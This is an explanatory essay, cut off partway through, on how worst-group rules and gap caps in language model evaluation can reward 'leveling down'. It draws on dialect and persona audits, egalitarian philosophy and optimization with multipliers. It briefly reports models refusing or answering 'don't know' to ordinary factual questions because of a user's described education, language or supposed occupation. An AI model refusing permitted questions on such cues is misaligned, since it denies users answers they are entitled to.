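# Leveling down under worst-group rules and gap caps in language model evaluation

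## Group scores, worst-group rules and gap caps

In language model evaluation, leveling down means making a model worse for the groups of users it serves well without making it better for anyone else. Hardly any developer would do this on purpose, but some evaluation rules may reward it. The quality of a model's answers varies with the language or dialect of the question, and even with what users mention about their schooling. Evaluators therefore split their results by group, and some judge the whole model by a rule about the group scores.

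A worst-group rule, or maximin rule, prefers the model whose lowest group score is highest. When scores are errors or losses, so that lower is better, it is called a minimax rule. A gap cap, or disparity cap, passes a model only if the difference or ratio between its best and worst group scores stays within a set limit. Both are meant to help people whom a model serves badly. Philosophers have long objected that harming the better-off without benefiting anyone can satisfy some ideals of equality. Whether that objection also applies to these two rules depends on some exact definitions.

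### How a group gets its score

To compute group scores, the evaluator sorts test items or users into groups, marks each answer, and averages the marks within each group. Grouping by language takes less work than other groupings because a multilingual benchmark already has a separate test set for each language.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, starting from example questions that Amazon had published for it. A rule-based program rewrote the questions from standard American English into five other dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. With variations in punctuation and typos, this made 720 prompts, which the auditors entered by hand. Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the fabric and care instructions, but answered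 "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. Across the audit, Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in the minoritized dialects, and typos widened the gap.

Evaluations usually define literacy and demographic groups with a cue in the prompt. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts a short description of the user, pitched at one of three reading levels, before factual questions. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe biomedical questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3 got 40.79% right for "advanced" readers, 41.16% for "developing" ones and 31.03% for "foundational" ones. Anthropic has long since replaced this 2024 model, but the method applies to any model.

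Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did much the same in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, using short user bios that varied education, English proficiency and country of origin. They marked each multiple-choice answer as correct, incorrect or refused, and scored each group by its share of correct answers, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a mistake. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the bio described a less educated, non-native English speaker, against 3.61% with no bio. Accuracy dropped most for bios that combined little education with non-native English, which suggests that it matters how an evaluator draws the group boundaries.

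Scores of this kind measure how a model responds to a cue, which is not the same as how well it serves real people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their machine-written bios may caricature the users they represent, which may exaggerate the results. Benchmarks that compare languages have a related weakness. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) point out in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* that such benchmarks treat the language, rather than its speakers, as the beneficiary. The speakers might care far more about a good predictive keyboard than about accurate part-of-speech tagging.

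An advantage of cue-based tests is that every group gets the same questions, so the ten points that Claude Sonnet 3 lost on PubMedQA can't come from harder questions. Often the model could produce the answer but didn't. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated self-description changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them the model gave a don't-know response to a question it had answered without the description. In another case, a model declined to name Greece as the country whose parliament is the Vouli because the user was supposedly a safecracker. Fixing faults like these should not worsen the answers any other group gets, so at least some gaps can close without a sacrifice.

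### Averages, gaps and five invented models

Write s₁, s₂ and so on for a model's group scores, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the groups' shares of the population, which sum to 1. Four summaries will do for most purposes:

- The average is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, each group counting by its size.
- The worst-group score is the lowest of the s values.
- The gap as a difference is the highest score minus the lowest.
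- The gap as a ratio is the lowest score divided by the highest, so that 1 means perfect equality.

In practice, the average is often unweighted. Choudhury and Deshpande came across no work on multilingual models that used a weighted average, and they presumed this was because weights are hard to determine and justify. Variance is another measure of inequality. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance across a model's losses in different languages. This is equivalent to a gap of zero in those losses, and a model can meet it at any level of quality.

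Models with similar average scores can have very different worst-group scores. Choudhury and Deshpande give an example from part-of-speech tagging on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. XLM-R averaged 72.6 across languages and MMTE averaged 72.3, but XLM-R scored 15.9 in its worst language, while MMTE scored 43.1. A score as low as 15.9 may also reflect the test set for that language, and Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining outliers critically before applying a rule to them.

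The table below gives five invented models, scored from 0 to 100 on three groups that make up 60%, 25% and 15% of users.

| Model | Group 1 (0.60) | Group 2 (0.25) | Group 3 (0.15) | Average | Worst-group score | Gap (difference) | Gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 84.0 | 70 | 20 | 0.778 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 70 | 78.0 | 70 | 10 | 0.875 |
| C | 84 | 79 | 74 | 81.25 | 74 | 10 | 0.881 |
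| D | 95 | 82 | 74 | 88.6 | 74 | 21 | 0.779 |
| E | 75 | 75 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 0.5 | 0.993 |

Group 1 scores ten points lower in B than in A, and Groups 2 and 3 score the same in both. This is a pure case of leveling down, which means lowering a better-off group's score without raising any other group's score.

D scores higher than A for all three groups, so the move from A to D is a Pareto improvement, a change that raises at least one group's score and lowers none. It still widens the gap from 20 points to 21, because Group 1 gains five points and Group 3 only four. The ratio of the lowest score to the highest rises very slightly, from 0.778 to 0.779, so D is more equal by that measure. D is less equal by the ratio of error rates, though. The worst-served group's error rate is three times the best-served group's in A (30 against 10) and more than five times in D (26 against 5). Anyone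 who writes a gap cap has to choose among these measures, and the choice affects which model counts as more equal.

Real model upgrades that are Pareto improvements can also widen the gap between groups or narrow it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Akpinar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat the older Sonnet 3 by about 20 points at every reading level. The difference between the best and worst levels rose from 2.52 to 2.62 points, or about one question in the 993 they used, while the ratio of the worst score to the best rose from 0.76 to 0.92. On PubMedQA, the same upgrade also raised scores at all three levels, but it cut the difference from about 10 points to under 4.

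C is a harder case. Compared with A, Group 1 loses six points, Group 2 gains one and Group 3 gains four. If the gains required the losses, this is a trade between groups and not leveling down, whether or not people find the trade acceptable. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the same distinction in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to losses for advantaged groups that have no causal link to improvements for disadvantaged ones.

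Whether a loss was needed depends on what else the developer could have built. If only A, B and C were attainable, C looks like a trade. If D was also attainable, C no longer looks like one, because D gives Group 3 the same 74 and every other group more. Identifying a trade therefore requires a judgment about which models were attainable, as well as the scores of the two models being compared, and outsiders often have little to base that judgment on. E scores half a point higher than D for Group 3, but 20 points lower for Group 1 and 7 lower for Group 2. If no attainable model could have given Group 3 that half point with smaller losses for the other groups, the definition counts the move from D to E as a trade too, because it doesn't limit the size of the losses.

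Training one model on many languages slightly hurts performance in the languages with the most data, according to earlier work that Choudhury and Deshpande review. Developers accept this trade because the shared model helps languages with little labeled data. But for one such model, mBERT, the same work found that the 30% of languages with the least training data did worse than with no pretrained model at all.

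### Who reports group scores

Developers mostly don't publish the figures these calculations need. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside the developer. They found no evaluation of unequal performance across groups in 121 of the 186 release reports. They also graded the reports' detail on this topic from 0 to 3, where 1 means a vague mention. Industry releases averaged 0.70 and academic releases averaged 1.62.

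Third parties evaluate unequal performance more than developers do. The survey has 386 entries on it from third parties and 224 from developers, and the developers' figure includes the 121 blanks. An entry is one model in one source, so a single comparison of many models can count many times.

Reuel and colleagues list subgroup accuracy, ratios of lowest to highest score and worst-case subgroup performance among the common metrics, but they don't count how often each is used. It is still unclear how often evaluators base a decision on a worst-group score or a gap. The older literature on multilingual models suggests that researchers didn't do so very often, since they usually picked the model with the best plain average when none won on every language.

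### Diagnosis, selection and training

The same number can be used for different purposes. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish fairness *measures*, which describe how unequal a system's behavior is, from fairness *methods*, which change the system to improve the measure. For language models, it helps to add a third purpose between these two, choosing among existing models.

In diagnosis, an evaluator computes the gap or the worst-group score to find where a model fails. A 20-point gap in model A is a reason to examine Group 3's results. The evaluator has no incentive to lower any group's score, since lowering Group 1's to 80 would only hide the finding.

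Using score gaps to diagnose a model can mislead, because not every gap is a fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a predictive model that does as well as possible for every group will generally not score equally across them, because differences in the groups' data lead to different best attainable scores. Two languages with different test sets are an obvious example. The persona tests largely avoid this problem because every group gets the same questions.

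When a criterion determines which model a company releases, a customer buys or a leaderboard ranks first, it also influences what developers build next. If it ranks B above A, a developer who has A has a reason to turn it into B. If the list of candidates is fixed, however, the criterion can only select a degraded model that somebody has already made.

When the criterion is used as a training target, it can make a model worse on Group 1 without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the model's parameters in whatever direction improves the objective, and doing worse on Group 1 may be the easiest way to shrink the gap. Much of the work on group fairness trains models for the highest average accuracy, subject to a constraint that results be equal or nearly equal across groups. Choudhury and Deshpande warn that requiring near-equal accuracy can lower a model's overall accuracy, and that guarantees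 from training don't easily carry over to test data.

Harvey and colleagues present their audit as a way to find harm, and suggest that if the system has quality thresholds, auditors set equivalent ones for each dialect. If the company then holds back a chatbot that misses one of these thresholds, the audit has become a release rule, possibly without much notice. It then matters a good deal whether the rule requires a minimum quality in every dialect or a small difference in quality between dialects.

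## The leveling-down objection in ethics and the replies to it

A limit on differences in quality resembles the view in ethics that inequality between people is bad in itself. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone who holds this view must see something good in leveling down. Their arguments concern people's lives, so their conclusions may not all apply to the accuracy of a model's answers for different groups of users.

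### What the objection claims

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two ways of believing that people should be equally well off. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually that unequal treatment can be unjust, without claiming that inequality is bad in itself.

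The leveling-down objection targets the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose a disaster leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else. It helps nobody, but it removes the inequality, so on the telic view it must be an improvement in one respect. Parfit gives the harsher example of blinding everyone who can see, without giving their eyes to the blind. An egalitarian who regrets natural inequalities has to say that this too would be better in one way.

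The leveling-down objection doesn't apply to giving the eyes to the blind, because the blind benefit from what the sighted lose. Parfit imagines a world in which every birth produces twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the blind twin. He is inclined to accept this policy, which spares half the population from blindness.

Hardly any egalitarian would recommend blinding people. Only a strict egalitarian, who thinks that nothing except equality makes a distribution better, would do so, and most egalitarians also care how well off people are. But saying that leveling down would be wrong on balance does not answer the objection, because the critics claim that nothing about it is good.

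### The premise that carries the weight

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces most of the objection's force to a premise that people rarely state. Temkin calls it the Slogan and Parfit calls it the Person-affecting Claim. With it, the argument is short:

1. Blinding the sighted is better for nobody in any respect.
2. Nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
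3. So blinding the sighted is not better in any respect, and the equality it produces has no value of its own.

Someone might deny step 1 and say that inequality is in itself bad for the people at the bottom. Parfit thinks this confuses two comparisons. A person who has never heard of some richer strangers would be better off if she were as rich as they are, but she would gain nothing if the strangers became as poor as she is. Inequality can also cause envy or give some people power over others, but then leveling down would help someone, and the example would no longer isolate inequality itself.

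Temkin attacks step 2. In one counterexample, a generation can either use up its natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, since the parents gain and the children they have would not otherwise exist. Most people still think it is the worse choice. A defender of step 2 can reply that it covers only choices that don't affect who exists, and that leveling down is normally such a choice.

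In Temkin's other counterexample, the same people exist in both outcomes. Mass murderers fare better than saints in the afterlife, although nobody fares worse than they would under a just arrangement. Many people still think something is wrong with this. John Broome answered that the injustice is itself bad for the saints. Temkin doubts this, because the saints might not know about the murderers, or might not mind. He then considers a case with only sinners, who all live better than they deserve. Their undeserved luxury is hardly bad for them. Broome replies that this case involves no injustice, because desert only determines how people should fare relative to each other. Temkin thinks this can't be right, since a punishment can be too severe regardless of how anyone else fares.

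Readers who don't believe in desert may find none of this persuasive. Parfit is one of them, but he still draws a lesson from the case. He rejects retribution because it seems to require a kind of free will that makes no sense, not because suffering does the wrongdoer no good. If "it would be good for nobody" isn't enough reason to reject retribution, it is unclear why it should be enough to reject equality.

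One could defend the premise by saying that injustice is always bad for someone, whether or not they feel it. But then egalitarians could say the same about inequality, and the premise would no longer rule anything out.

Parfit and Temkin draw different conclusions from the weakness of the premise. Temkin thinks that without it, the objection amounts to little more than a claim egalitarians already accept. Parfit thinks the objection has great force, though it isn't decisive, and that the premise adds nothing to it. Parfit's view seems possible, because a person can reject the general premise and still think, after considering the blinding case, that the equality blinding would bring is worth nothing.

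### Replies that keep a place for equality

Pluralist egalitarians value both equality and people being better off, and they accept that leveling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Parfit gives an example of how the two values can combine. Most pluralists would prefer half the people at 199 and half at 200 to everyone at 150, because the inequality is tiny and the gain is large. They would not prefer half at 101 and half at 200 to everyone at 150, because the average rises by only half a point and the gap is 99.

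Some pluralists, whom Parfit calls moderates, hold that inequality never makes an outcome worse overall if it harms nobody. Parfit argues that equality can still count for a lot on this view. When nobody loses, a big increase in inequality requires a big gain for someone, so the gain can always outweigh it. But when somebody does lose, moderates can object to the inequality. They may prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, although the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose.

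Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he holds that nobody should bring it about. Parfit (2012) argues that a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be mistaken about which facts count. A theory that gave a little weight to people's eye color would be wrong to do so, even if other considerations always outweighed it.

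The overall verdict matters more to someone writing an evaluation rule than it does in this dispute. A pluralist can prefer the better model because the gain in quality outweighs the gap, but a gap cap alone doesn't allow that trade-off because it depends only on the gap.

In *Giving Up Levelling Down*, Brown (2003) argues that the objection relies on a phrase nobody has analyzed, "better in a respect". Brown proposes an analysis and concludes that, under it, the objection applies equally to the priority view, which people usually adopt to avoid the objection. For example, suppose half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and someone values each life at the square root of its level, so that gains count for less the better off a person already is. The unequal state is then as good as everyone being at 145.7, which is the average of 150 minus a deduction of 4.3 for inequality. Leveling everyone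 down to 100 lowers the average by 50 but also removes the deduction. The objection depends on whether removing the deduction is an improvement in a respect or only a feature of one way of writing the sum, and the overall ranking doesn't settle this.

Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, deny that the ideal of equality favors leveling down. Their example is a lifeboat that will sink with all three passengers unless one goes overboard. If equality concerns only the pattern of distribution, it seems to favor letting all three drown. Christiano and Braynen propose instead that equality favors states where everyone is better off over states where everyone is worse off. They take the attainable distribution with the highest average welfare, divide its total equally, and treat the result as the ideal. The further a state is from that ideal, the more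 unjust it is.

The measure of distance then matters a great deal. Suppose two people are at 10 and 6, and the alternative is for both to be at 6. The ideal is 8 for each. In both states, each person is two units from the ideal, so adding up the distances gives a tie. Christiano and Braynen avoid this with a rule that a state always counts as less unjust if it is better for some and worse for none. Mittelstadt and colleagues class the resulting view as a form of pluralism, and the rule does seem to bring concern for welfare into the measure of distance.

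Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection more simply. They don't think unequal states are bad, so they needn't think removing one is good. As Parfit puts their position, people who are worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but they have no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

The drawback is that a deontic egalitarian can't object to inequality when nobody has done anything wrong. Parfit describes two halves of humanity that don't know about each other, one at 100 and the other at 200. A deontic egalitarian can't say that it would be better if both were at 140. Or suppose someone is about to hand out goods in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. If equal shares mattered only as a way to avoid favoritism, the uneven result wouldn't need correcting, because nobody showed any favoritism.

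O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism don't fit neatly on either side of Parfit's division, and that nobody can settle which inequalities matter without first saying how inequality is bad. Social egalitarians, for instance, object to inequality when it stops people from living together as equals by making some servile and others arrogant. On a view like this, whether leveling down does any good depends on how it affects the relations between people.

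### Views that escape the objection

According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians also favor helping the worse-off, but their reason is that these people are worse off than others. Parfit explains the difference by analogy with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Likewise, on the priority view, benefits to badly off people matter more because of their own low level of well-being, whether or not anyone else is better off.

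A common way to write the priority view is that the value of an outcome is g(v₁) + g(v₂) + …, where v₁, v₂ and so on are how well off each person is, and g always rises but more slowly at higher levels. Lowering one person without raising another therefore always reduces the total. The slope of g determines how large a loss to the better-off the view allows for a given gain to the worse-off. Moving Parfit's two isolated halves of humanity from 100 and 200 to 140 each costs the better-off 60 and gives the worse-off 40. This is an improvement only if a unit of benefit between 100 and 140 counts, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as a unit between 140 and 200. Parfit offers no formula for the right amount of priority and says that people must use their judgment.

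Temkin objects that the priority view isn't about equality. If people at 20 and 10 rise to 2,000 and 1,000, the gap between them grows from 10 to 1,000, but on the priority view nothing has been lost. He also argues, following the philosopher Ingmar Persson, that prioritarians aren't entitled to appeal to the idea that only effects on people matter. They think that ten units for a badly off person improve the world more than ten units for a well-off one. Since both people would gain the same amount, the extra improvement benefits no one. A prioritarian can answer that the ten units at least go to someone, whereas leveling down gives nothing to anyone. Persson's argument still weakens the case for giving up equality in favor of priority on the grounds that only effects on people matter.

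Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough for a good life and tolerate inequality above that level. They see no value in pulling down the better-off, since doing so lifts nobody to that level. But on a pure version of the view, there isn't much harm in it either if the people pulled down still have enough.

John Rawls's difference principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. Rawls applies it only to the basic institutions of a society and combines it with principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity. Parfit finds three different views in Rawls's book of what the principle implies about a change that benefits the better-off and leaves the worst-off where they were. In one passage the equal distribution is preferable, in a diagram the two are equally good, and a remark about efficiency implies that the unequal one is better.

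Parfit thinks the last of these is Rawls's real view. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and such people would have no reason to refuse a gain that doesn't harm the worst-off. They would choose the lexical version of the principle, which first does as much as possible for the worst-off group, then for the next, and so on up to the best-off. Under this version, leveling down makes an outcome worse. It makes no difference under a version that considers only the worst-off group, or under a maximin rule for models that doesn't specify how to break ties.

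Rawls could be somewhat loose here because he assumed that the levels of different groups are "close-knit", meaning that any change for one group changes the others. This may be roughly true in an economy, but it is a much less natural assumption about the accuracy of a model's answers to different groups.

### From people's lives to group accuracy

Parfit's numbers measure benefits, so a rise from 9 to 10 does a person as much good as a rise from 99 to 100. Accuracy scores don't work this way, because a point on trivia isn't worth the same as a point on medical questions. A low group score also doesn't show that the people in the group are badly off. Rich executives who use a chatbot in their second language may get worse answers than poor native speakers. Any rule based only on group scores would then give the executives priority, even though the priority view would still favor the poor.

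Group averages can also hide unequal chances among individuals. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi argue that, on Broome's theory, fairness requires equal chances for individuals, and that equal performance across groups doesn't provide this. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time for each of two groups. In one, each member has an 80% chance of a right answer every time. In the other, four members in five always get a right answer and the fifth never does.

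Castro and Loi were replying to the philosopher Sune Holm, who discusses classification parity, the requirement that a classifier perform equally for different groups by some measure, such as its error rate. Critics complain that this requirement may force people to choose an algorithm that is worse for some groups and better for none. Holm identifies the complaint as a leveling-down objection and proposes reading the requirement as deontic egalitarianism, which gives defenders of parity a reply.

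On a deontic reading, the objection to unequal error rates is about how someone has treated people, for example by testing a product carefully on one group and hardly at all on another. The inequality itself is not a bad state of the world. This reading fits software better than it fits natural talents, since developers choose their data and decide when to release. It fits less well when one language has far less written text than another, because some of the gap in error rates is then more like Parfit's gust of wind.

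The deontic reading supports the motive for a parity rule more than the rule itself. A deontic egalitarian can say that a gap gives a reason for action only when closing it would help the worse-served group. A rule that demands equal error rates rejects the unequal model whether or not closing the gap would help that group. To match the deontic reasoning, the rule would have to depend on how the gap arose and whether anyone gains when it closes.

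Some people who write parity rules may not have the deontic reading in mind. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan (2023), in *Egalitarian Machine Learning*, treat "fairness" in this field as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature contains non-comparative complaints as well as comparative ones. If a program misses a patient's cancer, the patient has a non-comparative complaint, which would be just as serious if the program missed everyone else's cancer too.

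Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to show what goes wrong when developers judge fairness only by comparing groups. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones, meaning that it flags a smaller share of the Black patients who will develop the disease as high risk. The developers first change some of the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more future cancers but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that is worthwhile up to a point because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

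Suppose that at this point recall is 75% for Black patients and 85% for white patients, and going further would bring too many false alarms. The one remaining way to close the gap is to change some "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". The system would then miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, while Black patients would get the same predictions as before.

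The example works because doctors can't take recall from one patient and give it to another, though they may be able to do so with the scans that follow a prediction. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that a health authority may be able to screen only a limited share of the population. If every slot is full, removing a white patient from the list makes room for someone else, who may be a Black patient with a higher risk. Whether this is leveling down therefore depends on what happens outside the model. Most answers from a language model are like the predictions, because a good answer to a question in English uses up nothing that a speaker of Swahili needs.

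### When people defend leveling down

Some goods, which *Priority and Position* calls positional goods, are worth more to a person the less of them others have. One example is a qualification that helps people win jobs. If the better-off lose some of their advantage in the competition, the worse-off do better, even though nobody has given them anything. A prioritarian can therefore support the change, which levels down the qualification but not how well people's lives go.

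An advantage may also rest on an old injustice. Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, argues that courts have accepted leveling down too readily and should consider what it expresses and whether it shows equal concern for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Brake's discussion of American college sports, where colleges have long given prestigious men's teams far more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so Brake would allow some leveling down to a baseline that wasn't set by male privilege. Much of this would be redistribution, since money taken from one team can go to another. Ending the custom of putting football players in a hotel the night before home games to keep them under control would be a purer case of leveling down. Brake sees little sense in extending the custom to women's teams and would change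 the model of the athlete behind it.

Judges regularly have to choose between leveling up and leveling down once they find an unlawful difference in treatment, and Huq (2022) examines how they choose in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*. Brake's test explains why the same remedy can look different from case to case. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. Black residents got formal equality, but the closures also conveyed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones.

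Benton County, Oregon, also withdrew a benefit from everyone, but for nearly the opposite reason. In March 2004 its commissioners were about to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples when the state's attorney general threatened to sue, according to The Advocate's *Oregon county postpones issuing gay marriage licenses* (2004). The commissioners then stopped issuing licenses to anyone until the courts had ruled. Democracy Now!'s *Oregon County Temporarily Bans All Marriage* (2004) quotes one commissioner as saying, "We need to treat everyone in our county equally." Brake defends the suspension as a temporary tactic for extending marriage to same-sex couples, and notes that gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. This defense depends on the suspension's purpose and on its being temporary, so a permanent end to marriage licenses would have been much harder to justify.

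### Whether these defenses fit machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that these defenses rarely justify leveling down in machine learning. Each defense appeals to some further goal, such as ending a privilege or forcing a reform, and people who apply fairness methods seldom name one. Most leveling down in machine learning is unintentional, and it is hard to see in standard reports because they give only the gap between groups. A worse classifier creates pressure for reform only if somebody notices it and is in a position to act.

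They acknowledge that a developer could deliberately degrade a model for its best-served group, to make it unsellable until it works for everyone. This is more likely to work if that group is also the largest group of customers. But publicly withholding the model until it improves would be a closer parallel to Benton County. A company that quietly gives some users worse answers puts pressure on nobody, because those users may never find out.

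The competition defense deserves the most careful test. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it applies only if a model distributes a known, limited quantity of some output, which classifiers don't do. Their argument holds for a cancer classifier, which can flag any number of patients, but not for a model that ranks job applicants for a set number of interviews.

Suppose 200 people apply for 20 interviews, 100 from each of two groups, and each group contains 20 strong candidates. The model identifies the strong candidates in Group 1 perfectly. It can't distinguish between candidates in Group 2, so it gives each of them a 20% chance of being strong. Ranking applicants by these estimates gives all 20 interviews to Group 1. The developer then closes the accuracy gap by making the model give everyone in Group 1 a 20% chance too, and a lottery chooses among all 200 applicants. The table compares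 this lottery with a third policy, which keeps the accurate predictions and reserves ten interviews for each group. The figures for the lottery and for Group 2's reserved places are averages.

| Policy | Group 1 interviews | Group 2 interviews | Strong candidates interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for Group 1 only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Uninformative for both groups | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Accurate for Group 1, ten places per group | 10 | 10 | 12 |

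Degrading the model helps Group 2, which goes from no interviews to ten. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see pure leveling down, since Group 1's score falls and Group 2's stays the same. So the general claim by Mittelstadt and colleagues is too strong here. But reserving places gives Group 2 the same ten interviews and finds three times as many strong candidates. The competition justifies moving interviews from one group to the other, but not making the predictions worse. Employment law may restrict reserved places, though deliberately making predictions worse for one group would also treat the groups differently.

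If the employer instead interviews everyone whose estimate passes a threshold, the groups no longer compete for places at this stage. Making the model worse for Group 1 then makes its strong candidates lose their interviews and does not benefit Group 2.

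## How a gap cap rewards worse service to the better-off

A rule can encourage leveling down even if nobody defends the practice. Suppose an evaluator approves a model only if its best and worst group scores differ by at most 10 points, and applies this cap to the five invented models A to E.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Gap | Under a 10-point cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 20 | fails |
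| B | 80 | 78 | 70 | 10 | passes |
| C | 84 | 79 | 74 | 10 | passes |
| D | 95 | 82 | 74 | 21 | fails |
| E | 75 | 75 | 74.5 | 0.5 | passes |

A fails the gap cap and B passes, although the only difference is that Group 1 scores ten points lower under B. D also fails, although it beats A for every group and beats B by 15, 4 and 4 points. If these three were the only candidates, the evaluator would have to approve B, which no group has any reason to prefer.

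A developer who has D, the best model, can get the best passing result by making it worse for Group 1, which is 60% of its users. Adding C and E to the list makes the outcome look more reasonable, because C has the highest average of the listed models that pass, 81.25, and serves Group 3 as well as D does. But lowering D's Group 1 score from 95 to 84 gives scores of 84, 82 and 74, which pass the cap with an average of 82.0. The damaged model is at least as good as C for every group.

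A developer can make any model that fails a gap cap pass it just by lowering every score that is too far above the worst one. A Pareto improvement can also turn a pass into a fail. For example, model B fails if Group 1's score rises from 80 to 81 and the other scores stay the same.

This happens because the difference between two scores doesn't show how high they are. Halving all of A's scores gives 45, 39 and 35, which also passes, even though Group 3 has now lost half its correct answers too. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the general problem "strict egalitarianism by default". Developers may care about much more than equality, but their fairness measure records only equality. Choosing the passing model with the highest average rules out the halved model, but not the damaged version of D.

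### When an optimizer will lower the best group's score

A training program that maximizes the average score subject to a cap can arrive at the same result by itself. Let Group 1 be the best served, Group 3 the worst served, and c the largest gap allowed. A standard technique replaces the hard limit with a price λ, called a multiplier, on each point of gap beyond c. The program then maximizes

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ − λ(s₁ − s₃ − c),

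which is the same as

(w₁ − λ)s₁ + w₂s₂ + (w₃ + λ)s₃ + λc.

The gap penalty λ moves weight from the best-served group, Group 1, to the worst-served, Group 3, and leaves Group 2's weight unchanged. With the population shares from the table, a penalty of 0.20 gives the three groups weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Correct answers for Group 1 still improve the objective, but by less than they would without the penalty. At a penalty of 0.70, the weights are −0.10, 0.25 and 0.85, so a wrong answer to someone in Group 1 improves the objective. Group 1's weight becomes negative when λ exceeds w₁, the group's share of the population.

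How high the penalty λ rises depends on what could close the gap besides lowering Group 1's score. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes constrained training as a game in which one player adjusts the model and another sets the penalties on the constraints. Suppose the second player keeps raising λ while the gap exceeds the cap. If the model can improve Group 3 with little loss to the other groups, the gap closes while λ is still low, and Group 1 keeps a positive weight. Otherwise, λ rises until lowering Group 1's score becomes worthwhile. If that score can be lowered without affecting anything else, λ settles at exactly w₁, because allowing one more point of gap would let Group 1 score one point higher, and that point has weight w₁.

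Suppose that in model D, raising Group 3 by one point lowers Group 2 by two, perhaps because the two groups compete for space in the training data. Narrowing the gap by a point through this trade lowers the average by 2 × 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.35. Lowering Group 1 by a point instead lowers the average by 0.60, so the program uses the trade first. The trade stops when Groups 2 and 3 meet at about 76.7, and the program makes the rest of the required reduction by lowering Group 1 to about 86.7. If raising Group 3 by one point lowered Group 2 by four, the trade would lower the average by 0.85. The program would then take all 11 points from Group 1 and leave Group 3 unchanged.

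A loss to Group 1 may also produce a gain for Group 3, even if a much smaller one. Under the program, any such trade is better than an equal loss to Group 1 that helps no one, because Group 3's gain narrows the gap further and raises the average. Pure leveling down therefore begins only when no further loss to Group 1 would help Group 3.

Making the best-off group worse off barely lowers the average when that group is small. If Group 1 made up 5% of users and Group 2 made up 80%, taking 11 points off Group 1 would lower D's average by 0.55 points instead of 6.6. For each point cut from the gap, the two-for-one trade with Group 2 would lower the average by 1.45 points, while making Group 1 worse off would lower it by 0.05.

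How much the objective falls when a group gets worse service depends on that group's weight, which need not match its share of real users. Multilingual work commonly uses unweighted averages. With 50 languages, each has a weight of 0.02, so lowering the English score by 11 points lowers the average by only 0.22 points, even if most users write in English. An evaluator who combines a gap cap with such an average allows service to the largest group of users to get worse with almost no loss in the objective.

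Tighter caps also affect groups in the middle. Under a 5-point cap, if no useful trades are available, the program would lower both Group 1 and Group 2 in model D to 79. Under a cap of zero, every group gets 74. Diana and colleagues point out that unless the lowest achievable error happens to be the same for every group, equalizing error rates may require artificially raising some group's error with no benefit to anyone else. Their own method limits the highest errors but not the gaps between groups, and it never gives a group a negative weight.

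This assumes that the program can lower one group's score without lowering the others'. A very simple model may have too few adjustable parameters to do that. A language model can more easily do so because it can usually detect the language of a prompt, and often the dialect. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, methods that enforce parity tend to both improve results for the disadvantaged group and worsen them for the advantaged one, and experiments with parity constraints have produced both effects.

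### Differences, ratios and error ratios

The choice of gap measure already affected how A compared with D, and it also affects how much worse a model must serve the better-off group to meet a cap. These three invented models each serve two groups.

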